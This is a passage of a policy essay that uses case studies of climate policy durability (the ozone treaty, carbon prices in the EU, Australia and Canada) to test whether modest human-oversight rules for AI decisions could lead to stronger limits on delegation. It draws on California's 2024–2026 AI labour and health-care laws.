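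The EU's climate law partly protects the emissions cap from being weakened, because it requires the EU to cut its total emissions to 90 percent below their 1990 level by 2040. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, called his proposal to loosen the cap "completely climate-law proof". He may be right, which shows that a legal limit can still leave room to weaken a policy. The cap was on course to fall faster than the law required, so the Commission could loosen it without changing the legal limit. Governments had also made the target easier to meet by agreeing that foreign credits could supply up to five percentage points of it.

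### How the ozone treaty gathered support

Nina Kelsey, one of Meckling's co-authors, coined the term "green spiral", according to Legal Planet. The idea is close to Farber's "virtuous circle", in which clean industries support stricter policy and grow because of it. In *The Green Spiral* (2014), Kelsey examined why some international environmental negotiations succeed while others "flatline" after modest progress. She later applied the idea to the treaty that protects the ozone layer in *International Ozone Negotiations and the Green Spiral* (2021).

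That treaty, the Montreal Protocol, began modestly. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. These chemicals were common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) describes the ozone layer as the only planetary system that people have endangered and then started to restore.

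The American chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It led the industry's opposition to controls until 1986, then lobbied for a binding treaty and for strengthening it. Dialogue Earth attributes the change partly to commercial opportunity. In 1980, DuPont had patented a process for making the leading substitute, and it applied for more than 20 further patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. Falkner (2005) finds in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont and the British company ICI played an important part in shaping governments' positions.

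A producer that has closed its CFC plants and built new ones for substitutes has little to gain from a weaker Montreal Protocol, and would lose sales to anyone still making the cheaper product. Countries can withdraw, but the treaty restricts members' trade in these chemicals with non-members. Unusually, if members fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing countries. The decision binds every member without a new round of ratification. Because the treaty had both industry support and these rules, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to its durability.

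The timing also fits the green spiral poorly. DuPont had its first patent seven years before the treaty and changed its position one year before, so the treaty can't have started the spiral, although earlier American restrictions on spray cans might have. The science was also changing. Researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs in 1988, within days of a major scientific assessment that ozone was declining. The later tightening is better evidence for the spiral, because by then the treaty had led companies to invest in substitutes.

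DuPont could also be flexible because CFCs made up only about 2 percent of its sales and it expected to sell the replacements to the same customers. An oil company facing a stringent carbon price is in a very different position. In the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) warns that the case is "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular".

The green spiral that protected the ozone layer also built an industry that added to global warming. HFC-134a, the substitute DuPont patented, doesn't harm the ozone layer, but it traps over a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Governments didn't agree to phase down this family of chemicals until 2016.

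### Two carbon prices that fell

Australia's Labor government introduced its carbon price in July 2012, at A$23 a tonne. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the election of September 2013 on a promise to abolish it, and parliament did so ten months later. Labor had compensated households with tax cuts and higher benefits. Abbott kept the tax cuts, so voters could get rid of the carbon price without losing the most obvious thing it had paid for.

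The same government tried to weaken Australia's renewable energy target, with less success. After more than a year of negotiation, parliament reduced the target for 2020 from 41,000 to 33,000 gigawatt-hours, a cut of about a fifth. Wind and solar companies defended the target, and its cost was harder to see on an electricity bill.

The repeal of Australia's carbon price did not permanently settle its climate policy either. In 2023 a new Labor government required the emissions limits for the country's largest industrial sites to fall by 4.9 percent a year until 2030. The policy included nothing that an opponent could easily call a tax on households.

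Canada's consumer carbon charge is more surprising because it had a built-in ratchet much like Europe's. It started in 2019 at C$20 a tonne and rose every April, reaching C$80 in 2024, and was due to reach C$170 in 2030. The government returned about 90 percent of the money to households. A family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 in 2024–25. But people saw the charge whenever they bought petrol, while the rebate arrived in their bank accounts four times a year, and many didn't connect the two. Each scheduled increase also gave the Conservatives, who campaigned to "axe the tax", another chance to attack it.

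The Liberals themselves ended the charge they had created. Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister on 14 March 2025 and signed an instruction that day to reduce the rate to zero from 1 April. His cabinet could do this by regulation, without waiting for parliament to amend the law. The Liberals won the election four weeks after the rate fell to zero. Carney kept the separate carbon price for large industrial emitters.

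### What the surviving policies had in common

The table compares these cases with the American clean-energy credits, which Congress cut back in 2025. The entries are rough judgements.

| Policy | Organised beneficiaries | Cost visible to households | Who could loosen it | Change of governing party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Strong | Barely | Many governments together | Often, in member countries | Tightened repeatedly |
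| EU cap, 2009–23 | Weak, then growing | Slightly | EU governments and Parliament | Often, in member countries | Tightened repeatedly |
| EU cap, 2026 | Moderate | Somewhat | EU governments and Parliament | Often, in member countries | Slower cut proposed |
| Australian carbon price | Weak | Very | One parliament | Yes | Repealed |
| Australian renewables target | Strong | Slightly | One parliament | Yes | Cut by a fifth |
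| Canadian consumer charge | Weak | Very | One cabinet | No | Ended |
| Canadian industrial price | Moderate | Barely | One cabinet | No | Kept |
| American clean-energy credits | Strong | Barely | One Congress | Yes | Mostly cut back |

A change of government doesn't reliably predict which of these policies were loosened. The repeals in Australia and the United States followed one, but Canada's charge ended under the party that had introduced it, and the ozone treaty has outlasted dozens of governments. The threat of losing an election may matter as much as losing one, which would explain Carney's decision.

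Organised beneficiaries are a somewhat better explanation. Both policies that disappeared had few of them. But the American credits had a large industry behind them and were still badly weakened, while the EU tightened its cap for years before the cap had much of a lobby behind it. Spain's wind and solar companies couldn't save their subsidies either, once costs were out of control.

The visibility of a policy's cost best separates the policies that survived from those that didn't. Both carbon prices that households plainly noticed are gone, and every policy with a less visible cost has survived at least in part. Canada's two carbon charges are the most informative comparison. One law created both and the same prime minister decided on both, so legal form and the party in power can't explain why only the industrial charge survived. But that charge also had more organised supporters, such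 as companies that earned credits by emitting less than their limit, which could also explain its survival.

The American credits fit this explanation less well. Most voters never noticed their cost, but members of Congress looking for money to pay for tax cuts did. A broader explanation is that a policy is vulnerable when its cost is visible to whoever makes the decision. This is plausible, but it would fit almost any repeal, so it explains less.

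Legal form seems to affect how fast a policy is reversed more than whether it is reversed. Carney's cabinet took about two weeks, and Abbott's government took ten months. The EU is likely to take most of a year to agree on a slower cut, which will begin four years later. A delay of that length can be valuable if support for the policy is still growing.

The table has eight rows from five political arrangements, two or three of the rows aren't independent of each other, and anyone filling it in already knows how each case ended. Famous repeals are also easier to find than policies nobody tried to repeal. The comparison can rule out a simple claim, such as that a change of government is always to blame, but it can't show how much each of the other factors contributes.

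The EU's second carbon market, for road fuel and heating, may be a better test. It will include no free permits and, like Canada's charge, will raise prices that households notice, but no single government can cancel it as Canada's could. Its launch has already been delayed from 2027 to 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) reports that ministers have doubled the number of extra permits available if the price rises above €45. In July 2026 ten countries asked the Commission to reconsider the scheme as part of its review, and the Commission declined. If visible costs matter more than legal form, governments will probably delay or weaken this market again once households start paying.

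## The argument that modest AI oversight rules could lead to stronger limits

Suppose that a government lets an AI system refuse disability benefit claims, provided an official can overturn any refusal. If policy sequencing works for AI, this rule should make it easier, some years later, to let only officials refuse claims. The argument has six premises:

1. A government can adopt a modest human-oversight requirement now.
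2. The requirement creates groups that gain from it.
3. Those groups come to want stronger limits on delegation, and not merely more oversight.
4. They can outweigh the opposition.
5. The requirement survives and keeps its force in the meantime.
6. All this happens before delegation is too entrenched to limit.

Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole sequence only about 26 percent. The chance of getting strong limits by any route is higher, because a scandal or a court ruling could produce them without an earlier rule.

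### The climate mechanism behind each premise

Premise 1, that a government can adopt a modest requirement now, relies on Pahle and colleagues' account of barriers, in which a government blocked from a strict policy can still go as far as the tightest barrier permits. This premise is the easiest to defend because governments have already adopted many such requirements. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms, and the EU's AI Act contains such a requirement too.

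The coalition theory in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* supports premises 2 and 4, that the rule creates beneficiaries and that they can beat the opposition. Its model is California, where clean-technology investors helped pay to defend the state's climate law. A coalition can also win by dividing its opponents. *Building Winning Climate Coalitions* describes how American climate advocates designed policies to get support, or at least neutrality, from industrial unions and electric utilities. Supporters of an AI rule might not have to outspend the whole industry if some companies that use AI stayed neutral.

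Premise 3, that the beneficiaries will want stronger limits, is the weak step in the climate version, and it looks even weaker for AI. A wind farm sells a substitute for coal power, so its owners can gain when a carbon price closes coal plants. A company that sells software for reviewing AI decisions needs AI systems to keep making them, because its customers would have nothing to review if officials made all the refusals themselves. The argument therefore depends on groups that would prefer people to decide, such as the officials.

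Premise 5 depends on the kind of ratchet that has protected some climate policies. But an oversight requirement can lose its force even if the law doesn't change, because officials may start approving refusals without reading them. Carbon pricing is less exposed to this problem because anyone can look up the price of a permit. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) calls it "compliance without control" when companies satisfy audits and paperwork while the harm continues. He bases his argument on complex systems theory, not on the record of a particular rule.

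A modest rule might also satisfy the demand for a strict one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and companies developing advanced AI. In some games, players took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other goals. Games are weak evidence about real governments, but a government could plausibly pass a modest rule and then move on without strengthening it.

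Premise 6, that there is enough time, relies on path dependence, which here makes reform harder. An agency that delegates decisions to AI stops hiring caseworkers, and the longer it goes without them, the harder it is to go back. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that the case for robust intervention may weaken over time, even as regulators learn more. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works much better before the disease has spread. If AI is similar, a gradual sequence would delay strong limits past the years when they would be most effective.

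The argument might hold without premises 2 to 4 if the rule changed people's expectations directly, as in Bernstein and Hoffmann's account of catalytic effects. Claimants used to having an official to complain to might object if the official is removed, even if no company has earned anything from the rule. But people could just as easily get used to having a person sign off on a machine's decisions.

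### What writers on AI have borrowed from climate policy

Several writers have drawn lessons for AI from climate policy. None of them makes this exact argument, though some propose parts of it.

The closest proposal comes from a paper about cooperation, not climate policy. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) studies why AI developers might fail to follow agreements on safe and ethical AI. It warns that combining many proposals can undermine all of them, because people are less likely to adopt and stick to a demanding package. It suggests that starting with single policies that benefit those who join may work better. This resembles premises 1 and 2. But the participants who would benefit are AI developers, who have little reason to ask for limits on what their products may decide.

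Other writers have looked at climate institutions. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, compares AI governance with the systems that govern aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software. He finds it closest to the climate system, in which countries share broad goals, choose their own policies and face little enforcement. He offers this mainly as a forecast and acknowledges its weaknesses. Perlo asks what international AI summits should learn from the failures of the UN climate conferences.

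Stilinovic, Bailo and Hutchinson (2025), in *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons*, take climate policy as a model for flexible regulation. Kolt and colleagues also want rules that governments revise as they learn. They point out that the AI Act will be difficult to amend as a whole but allows simpler changes to some key provisions. It is unclear what evidence would lead the EU to add a system to the Act's high-risk list or remove one. The power to change the list could help modest rules lead to stronger limits, since regulators could extend the list without starting again, but they could also shorten it.

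Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, recommends acting now even if the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is small. It also advises data centre developers to provide jobs and tax revenue to host towns, as some wind and solar developers do. Here the coalition mechanism works against limits on AI, because a town that pays for its schools with a data centre's property taxes has a reason to oppose them.

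*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, argues that AI safety has plenty of policy proposals but no broad movement to push for them. It also gives a reason to doubt premise 4. Restraint is much harder to argue for with AI, it says, because AI's benefits are large, whereas nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. On the other hand, it notes that only a handful of companies lead AI development, compared with billions of emitters. That difference helps less with limits on delegation, which have to bind every office that uses an AI system.

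### An oversight requirement sends out bills

An oversight requirement has the same place in the sequence as the feed-in tariff, but the tariff pays its main beneficiaries, while an oversight requirement imposes costs on whoever sells or uses the AI system. The benefits of oversight are spread over everyone the system might wrongly refuse, so in Wilson's classification it belongs with carbon pricing.

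Compliance can cost companies enough to give them a reason to lobby against the rules. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2022) estimated what companies would pay to comply with the proposed AI Act. According to DataGuidance, the average was about €30,000 a year for each AI product, or roughly 17 percent of the total investment. The estimate covers human oversight along with other duties, such as record-keeping and accuracy.

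A modest oversight requirement resembles a weak carbon price more than a subsidy, and weak carbon prices have a mixed record. Households would barely notice its cost, which should help it last longer than the Australian and Canadian carbon charges did. But unlike the EU's emissions cap, the requirement doesn't tighten by default or raise money for national treasuries, and a finance ministry will probably see human review as a cost it can cut.

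The analogy with green industrial policy has some merit, because that policy doesn't always involve public money. A renewable portfolio standard makes electricity suppliers pay for renewable power. An oversight requirement similarly makes the users of AI pay for review, which provides income to whoever does the reviewing.

A modest requirement forces agencies to buy very little. If an agency can comply by giving an existing official a button that overturns refusals, the rule creates almost no new jobs or companies. A rule that required an hour of expert attention for each refusal would create many, but it would be much harder to pass. Premises 1 and 2 therefore conflict, since the features that make a rule easy to adopt also leave it with few beneficiaries. Feed-in tariffs largely avoided this problem in their early years because they could pay producers generously while adding little to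 each household's bill.

### An official's time does not get cheaper

In climate policy, cheaper solar power also eased the cost barrier. An official's time has not become cheaper in the same way, while the AI system that might replace her is quickly getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, which by their measure is 18 times as fast as the fall in the cost of lithium batteries.

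Invented prices can illustrate how a 13-fold fall would affect the cost of deciding a disability claim. An AI system reads the file and proposes a decision for €13. Under the oversight requirement, an official paid €52 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing the proposal, which costs another €13. Under a limit on delegation, the official uses the system's summary of the file but makes the decision herself, which takes 30 minutes and costs €26.

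| Cost per claim | Before | After a 13-fold fall | After a second 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system decides alone | €13.00 | €1.00 | €0.08 |
| AI system decides, official reviews | €26.00 | €14.00 | €13.08 |
| Official decides with the system's help | €39.00 | €27.00 | €26.08 |
| **Human share of the cost of a reviewed decision** | **50%** | **93%** | **99%** |

The amounts in euros are less alarming than the percentages. A reviewed decision costs half as much as before. Review adds €13 per claim in every column, and moving from review to a limit on delegation adds another €13. Cheaper AI therefore doesn't increase the amount either rule adds, but it doesn't reduce the extra cost of the stricter rule either, whereas cheaper solar panels did reduce the extra cost of stricter climate policy.

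The percentages matter once cheap AI lets an office make many more decisions. If the office has 100,000 claimants, having officials review each claim once a year costs €1.3 million. With AI decisions at €1 each, the office could recheck every claimant monthly for €1.2 million a year, but having officials review those decisions would cost €15.6 million. Monthly rechecks may well be a bad idea, but a minister who wanted them would now see human review as the main obstacle.

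They also matter where companies compete. Before the fall in price, an insurer that skips the review spends half as much to process a claim as a rival that does the review, and afterwards it spends a fourteenth as much.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same problem formally. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on the expert's experience and wage, and on how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right. A wrongly refused claim may not be discovered until an appeal many months later, which makes such decisions expensive to verify. The paper warns of a "verification cost disease", in which experts' wages rise faster than their efficiency, so checking becomes more expensive even though each check takes less time. Companies then have an incentive to use AI systems without affordable human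 oversight.

Wages needn't rise, however. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites economic research finding that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable in some tasks and less in others. If AI takes over much of the officials' other work, their time might cost less.

The 13-fold figure is also uncertain. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and they find that the fall slows to 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. But even a five-fold fall would raise the human share in the example from 50 to 83 percent.

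An office might instead spend its savings on a better AI system, which would keep the human share of the cost down. But if the better system made fewer mistakes, the review would look less necessary.

### Paying for oversight

A government could fix the first weakness by copying the climate sequence more closely and funding review tools, training and staff for oversight. This would be the true counterpart of green industrial policy. In USC Viterbi's *Why Talk About AI Governance if AI Isn’t Governable* (2025), Mayank Kejriwal proposes a related national policy of partnerships between universities and companies to support AI safety and interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Such funding would give researchers and companies an interest in oversight, though not necessarily in limits on delegation.

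Money for caseworkers would probably do more to make stronger limits possible later than money for monitoring software. Caseworkers can make the decisions that a later policy would stop agencies from delegating to AI, just as wind farms can replace the fossil fuel power that a later climate policy would restrict. Employing them would also preserve the skills an agency would need under such a limit. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) draws on earlier research on skill decay, and an official who rarely decides claims may gradually lose the ability to do it well.

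Paying them from the general budget would be risky, because a legislature looking for savings could cut their salaries the way Congress cut the clean-energy credits. A charge on AI use would be safer because, like the surcharge that paid for German solar power, it wouldn't compete with other public spending. *Resources* suggests a "token tax" on AI companies (tokens are the small units of text that language models process), though the revenue would go into a permanent public fund.

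A tax of this kind couldn't easily pay for the review in the example. Once an AI decision costs €1, a tax on that decision would need a rate of 1,300 percent to pay for a €13 review. The government would have to also tax the many uses of AI that need no review. That would spread the cost more thinly, as a feed-in tariff does, but it would also give the whole industry a reason to oppose the scheme.

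### Using AI to check AI

The cost problem might also shrink if AI made review cheaper. Suppose a second AI system checks every decision and passes the 5 percent that look doubtful to an official. After the 13-fold fall, a claim costs €1 for the decision, €1 for the automated check and an average of 65 cents for the official's time, or €2.65 in total instead of €14. Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings, because manual oversight may be ineffective across a very large number of users and settings.

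It is doubtful whether this still counts as human oversight. An official could in principle have stopped any of the decisions, which might satisfy the wording of a requirement, but nobody has looked at 95 percent of them. The official also sees only the mistakes the checking system can recognise. Kolt and colleagues warn that systems built on the same underlying model may fail in related ways, so a checker could miss the errors the first system makes.

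An agency could reduce this risk by using a checker built on a different model and sending officials a random sample of the unflagged decisions. Sampling 2 percent of them would add only about 25 cents to the cost per claim. The sample would help the agency estimate how often the two systems are both wrong about the same claim, though it wouldn't help most of the people they wrongly refuse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that oversight can be amplified but that nobody has shown it can scale indefinitely.

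Even if automated checking works well, it makes the next step in the sequence, a limit on delegation, harder to adopt. It cuts the cost of oversight but not the cost of the limit, which still requires 30 minutes of an official's time. In the example, the gap between the two rules grows from €13 per claim to about €24. AI might shorten those 30 minutes too, but an official who spends two minutes approving a system's draft is hardly making the decision. Automated checking also needs only a twentieth as much review time from officials, so there would be fewer reviewing officials, who are the people most likely to campaign for a limit.

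## Who gains from a human-oversight requirement, and what they want next

Under premises 2 and 3, a modest human-oversight requirement creates groups that gain from it and then come to want a limit on delegation. An official who reviews AI decisions might want such a limit, but a company whose software monitors the AI system would lose business under it.

Suppose again that deciding a benefit claim takes an official 30 minutes and reviewing an AI decision takes 15. If an office makes N decisions a year, delegates a share d of them to AI and has officials review a share r of those, the officials' work in minutes is

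H = N × [30(1 − d) + 15dr]

Suppose also that the software company charges €1 for each AI decision it monitors.

| Arrangement | Decisions a year | Officials' hours | Software company's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide every claim | 100,000 | 50,000 | €0 |
| AI decides, officials review everything | 100,000 | 25,000 | €100,000 |
| AI decides, officials review 5 percent | 100,000 | 1,250 | €100,000 |
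| AI rechecks everyone monthly, officials review everything | 1,200,000 | 300,000 | €1,200,000 |

The software company never gains from a limit, but officials have twice as much work under one as when they review everything, so they have a reason to want it. The reason is stronger if they review only 5 percent of decisions, but then few of them are left to campaign. They would have the most work if AI rechecked everyone monthly and they reviewed every result. No minister is likely to pay for that, but it means that even reviewers don't always gain from less delegation.

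### Professions that already had a limit

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024 (SB 1120) resembles the limit on delegation in the benefits example. Health insurers may use AI to assess requests for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) notes that this is consistent with federal guidance for Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that mainly cover older Americans.

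The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored the bill. Three insurers' associations opposed it unless the legislature removed the clinician's final say. The legislature kept that provision, and the state senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0. Patients had recently sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm to cut off payment for elderly people's rehabilitation too early, so the bill's supporters had a recognisable company to blame.

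SB 1120 applied an existing limit to insurers' use of AI. The legislature's own analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), notes that California law already barred anyone but a qualified clinician from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Physicians had also organised long before insurers used AI. The bill did not build on an earlier, more modest AI oversight rule, so it is not a success for sequencing.

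A defender of sequencing could reply that medical licensing was the early policy. By reserving medical work for licensed people, the state gave physicians a common interest and a reason to organise. This is the kind of policy feedback Pierson described, but it worked over generations, and the early policy was a limit on who may decide. The example therefore supports starting with a narrow limit more than it supports starting with oversight.

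Physicians also want something narrower than a general limit on delegation. Anna Yap, who spoke for the medical association at a hearing, said that doctors had used AI for years to help with diagnosis and were generally enthusiastic about it. According to the Mountain View Voice, she complained that insurers' tools don't get the scrutiny that the Food and Drug Administration gives to tools doctors use for treatment. Physicians lose income and authority when an insurer's system overrules them, but they may gain both from a system that lets them see more patients.

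Therapists won a similar protection in Illinois. In August 2025 the state barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork, and may use a treatment plan drafted by AI if they review and approve it first. The law thus combines a limit on delegation with an oversight requirement. The state's association of social workers supported it. Here too, the profession was already licensed, but competition from chatbots was new.

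A year later, California's legislature passed SB 903, a bill on AI in mental health care, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, explains that Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results.

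Nurses had mixed results in the same week. Their union, the California Nurses Association, sponsored AB 1979, which Newsom signed. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, clinics and hospitals must take reasonable steps from January 2027 to ensure that licensed staff keep their independent judgment when AI informs care. The law also bars AI from independently performing work that the state reserves for licensed people.

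But Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they override an AI recommendation. He argued that the bill would make the state's Labor Commissioner settle questions of clinical standards. The bill would also have restricted a legal defence that blames the clinician for failing to override the system. Nonalgorithmic points out that his veto message doesn't discuss that provision.

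California adopted a limit on delegation (AB 1979) and rejected a measure that would have made human oversight more effective (AB 2575), the reverse of what one would expect from a gradual sequence. Cost is a likely explanation, because AB 1979 mostly preserves boundaries that hospitals already observe, while AB 2575 would have given their staff a new legal claim.

### What the unions asked for

Unions have the clearest interest in limits on delegation because their members lose jobs when AI takes over decisions. In 2026 they pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills and told him that this would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of the nine, as Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports. The list that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) published includes both kinds of rule:

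| Law | What it requires | Kind of rule | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | A person must corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision that rests mainly on AI | Oversight | Labor federation and Teamsters |
| AB 1609 | Businesses must offer a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request | Access to a person | Communications workers |
| AB 1979 | AI may not independently do licensed clinical work | Limit | Nurses |
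| SB 928 | The California State University may not replace its faculty with AI | Limit | University faculty |
| AB 2148 | Employees and contractors in public schools must be people | Limit | Teachers |

SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is the modest requirement in this group. An employer may let software recommend firing someone if a person checks the recommendation against other relevant information. The bill was still hard to pass. Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to the new one. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes the Chamber's complaint about "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the Chamber also objected to compliance costs and potential penalties.

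Newsom signed the limits for university faculty and schools earlier in September, before the oversight requirement for employers. This suggests that a narrow limit can be easier to adopt than a broad oversight requirement. SB 928 restricts a single public university system, while SB 947 applies to private employers across the state and gave them a common reason to resist, much as the broad regulatory laws of the 1970s did. Premise 1 is that governments can adopt oversight requirements more easily than limits, but the number of organisations a rule covers may matter more than the kind of rule.

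The faculty law has a predecessor. In 2024 California required the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person. Sabrina Cervantes, the legislator who wrote that law, later wrote SB 928. This is ratcheting out, from one set of colleges to another, but the policy that spread was a limit from the beginning.

None of these unions owes its existence to AI regulation. They also didn't need to experience an oversight requirement before asking for limits, since they asked for both in the same session. Oversight might still have changed what some members wanted. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health provider Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had made it hard for her to work with software that scored her empathy. Her complaint came from working under an AI system, and an oversight rule could encourage such complaints by giving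 workers a person to complain to, though the Californian record doesn't test this.

The laws may also reflect unusual union leverage. Newsom had reached the end of his last scheduled legislative session and was expected to seek a presidential nomination that unions can influence. A governor without such ambitions might have signed fewer of the bills. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that supporters had to scale down some bills to get them passed. Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members.

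### Writers and actors

Hollywood unions won protections without a law. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. Under the writers' agreement, a studio can't require a writer to use AI or treat a script produced by AI as source material, which would let the studio pay a person less to rewrite it. The actors' agreement requires consent and payment when a studio creates a digital replica of a performer.

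These terms differ from both kinds of rule in the argument. A studio may still generate a script with AI, but the terms reduce how much it saves by giving that script to a writer. An actor can refuse a replica of herself, however good it is, or sell permission for one. The unions therefore did more to protect their members' pay and consent than to reserve creative decisions for people. Some members could gain from more replicas if the price were high enough.

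Both unions date from the 1930s, and the studios had no earlier AI oversight rule that could have created the unions' demands. But the unions learned to bargain over AI during the strikes, and SAG-AFTRA later cosponsored bills in the package that California's unions brought to Newsom. This resembles the catalytic effects that Bernstein and Hoffmann describe. Contracts are less durable than laws, however, because they typically last about three years and the union then has to defend the terms again.

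### The driver in a driverless truck

Heavy trucks are the best test of whether an oversight requirement grows stricter, because California had something close to such a requirement before the industry was ready to run trucks without drivers. FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* reports that in 2023 autonomous trucks over 10,001 pounds had to carry a human safety driver. E&E News, an energy and environment news service, instead describes large self-driving vehicles as prohibited. Either way, a heavy truck could not legally run there without a person in the cab.

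A safety driver is a strong form of oversight, since every truck needs one however well the software drives. The rule also had obvious beneficiaries in the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers. The union tried repeatedly to make a human operator permanent:

| Year | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AB 316, human safety operators in heavy autonomous trucks | Newsom vetoed it |
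| 2024 | AB 2286, a similar requirement for vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more | Newsom vetoed it |
| 2025 | AB 33, human operators in autonomous delivery vehicles | Passed the Assembly 57 to 7, then stalled in the Senate |
| 2026 | State rules opening the way to driverless trucks | Adopted in April; Teamsters sued in August |

Newsom called the 2023 bill "unnecessary" because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could already regulate the technology. According to the California Air Resources Board's summary, the 2024 bill, AB 2286, would also have required a report on the trucks' performance by 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever came later. The legislature could then have reconsidered the operator requirement with better evidence, but Newsom vetoed that bill too.

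The Office of Cecilia Aguiar-Curry (2025) promoted her bill, AB 33, as protecting both public safety and workers' livelihoods. According to LegiScan's *CA AB33*, two of its six sponsors were Republicans. A senator still had it moved to the inactive file in September 2025.

The Department of Motor Vehicles adopted its new rules the following April. The Teamsters called them "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of jobs and asked a court to stop the state from enforcing them (DiFeliciantonio 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). Within days, the companies Aurora and Kodiak had the first permits to test under the rules (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

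In this case the oversight requirement came first and had organised beneficiaries, but the state still loosened it. The union never asked for a stricter requirement because it spent four years defending the existing one. The requirement may have been especially weak because the state treated safety drivers as a stage of testing. California's system for lighter autonomous vehicles moves from testing with a driver to testing without one and then to commercial use, so each stage reduces human oversight rather than increasing it.

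The Teamsters won on robot managers but lost on trucks, where their demand was a greater threat to the industry. SB 947 lets employers use AI if someone checks its recommendations, so it adds a cost without closing a market. Requiring a permanent driver would have removed much of the reason to buy an autonomous truck. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) reports that the companies also argued that driverless trucks can save lives and ease a shortage of drivers. Teachers faced no comparable industry that would lose its main product if the law passed.

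### Businesses that earn money from oversight

The new beneficiaries of an oversight requirement are most likely to be businesses, and the laws of 2026 have begun to create them among auditors. With AB 1405 and SB 813, California became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to set up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems. A separate law, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits of chatbots that talk to minors. WilmerHale expects such audits to become more important to how companies comply with AI rules.

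An auditor who charges by the system has a reason to want more systems to need audits. If she charges €20,000 a year for each one and an agency stops using three of its ten systems to make decisions, she could lose €60,000 a year. She can reasonably back wider audits, stricter standards and heavier penalties for skipping an audit, which would make oversight more stringent without keeping any decision with people. German renewable energy companies were in a similar position when they reportedly resisted a carbon price meant to replace the support they received.

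A limit on delegating decisions to AI needn't eliminate auditors' work. If officials make the decisions with help from an AI system, somebody may still have to check the system for bias. California's SB 503, for example, applies to AI that aids clinical decisions and requires those who use it to monitor it for biased effects. An audit industry could accept limits that leave AI in an advisory role, but it has little reason to fund the campaign for them.

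Companies that sell monitoring software have the same interest, less mixed with others, as the benefits example shows. Law firms gain too, because every new rule creates demand for legal advice, whether it requires people to review decisions or bans delegating them. But law firms also advise the companies that oppose the rules, so they are unlikely to lobby for either kind.

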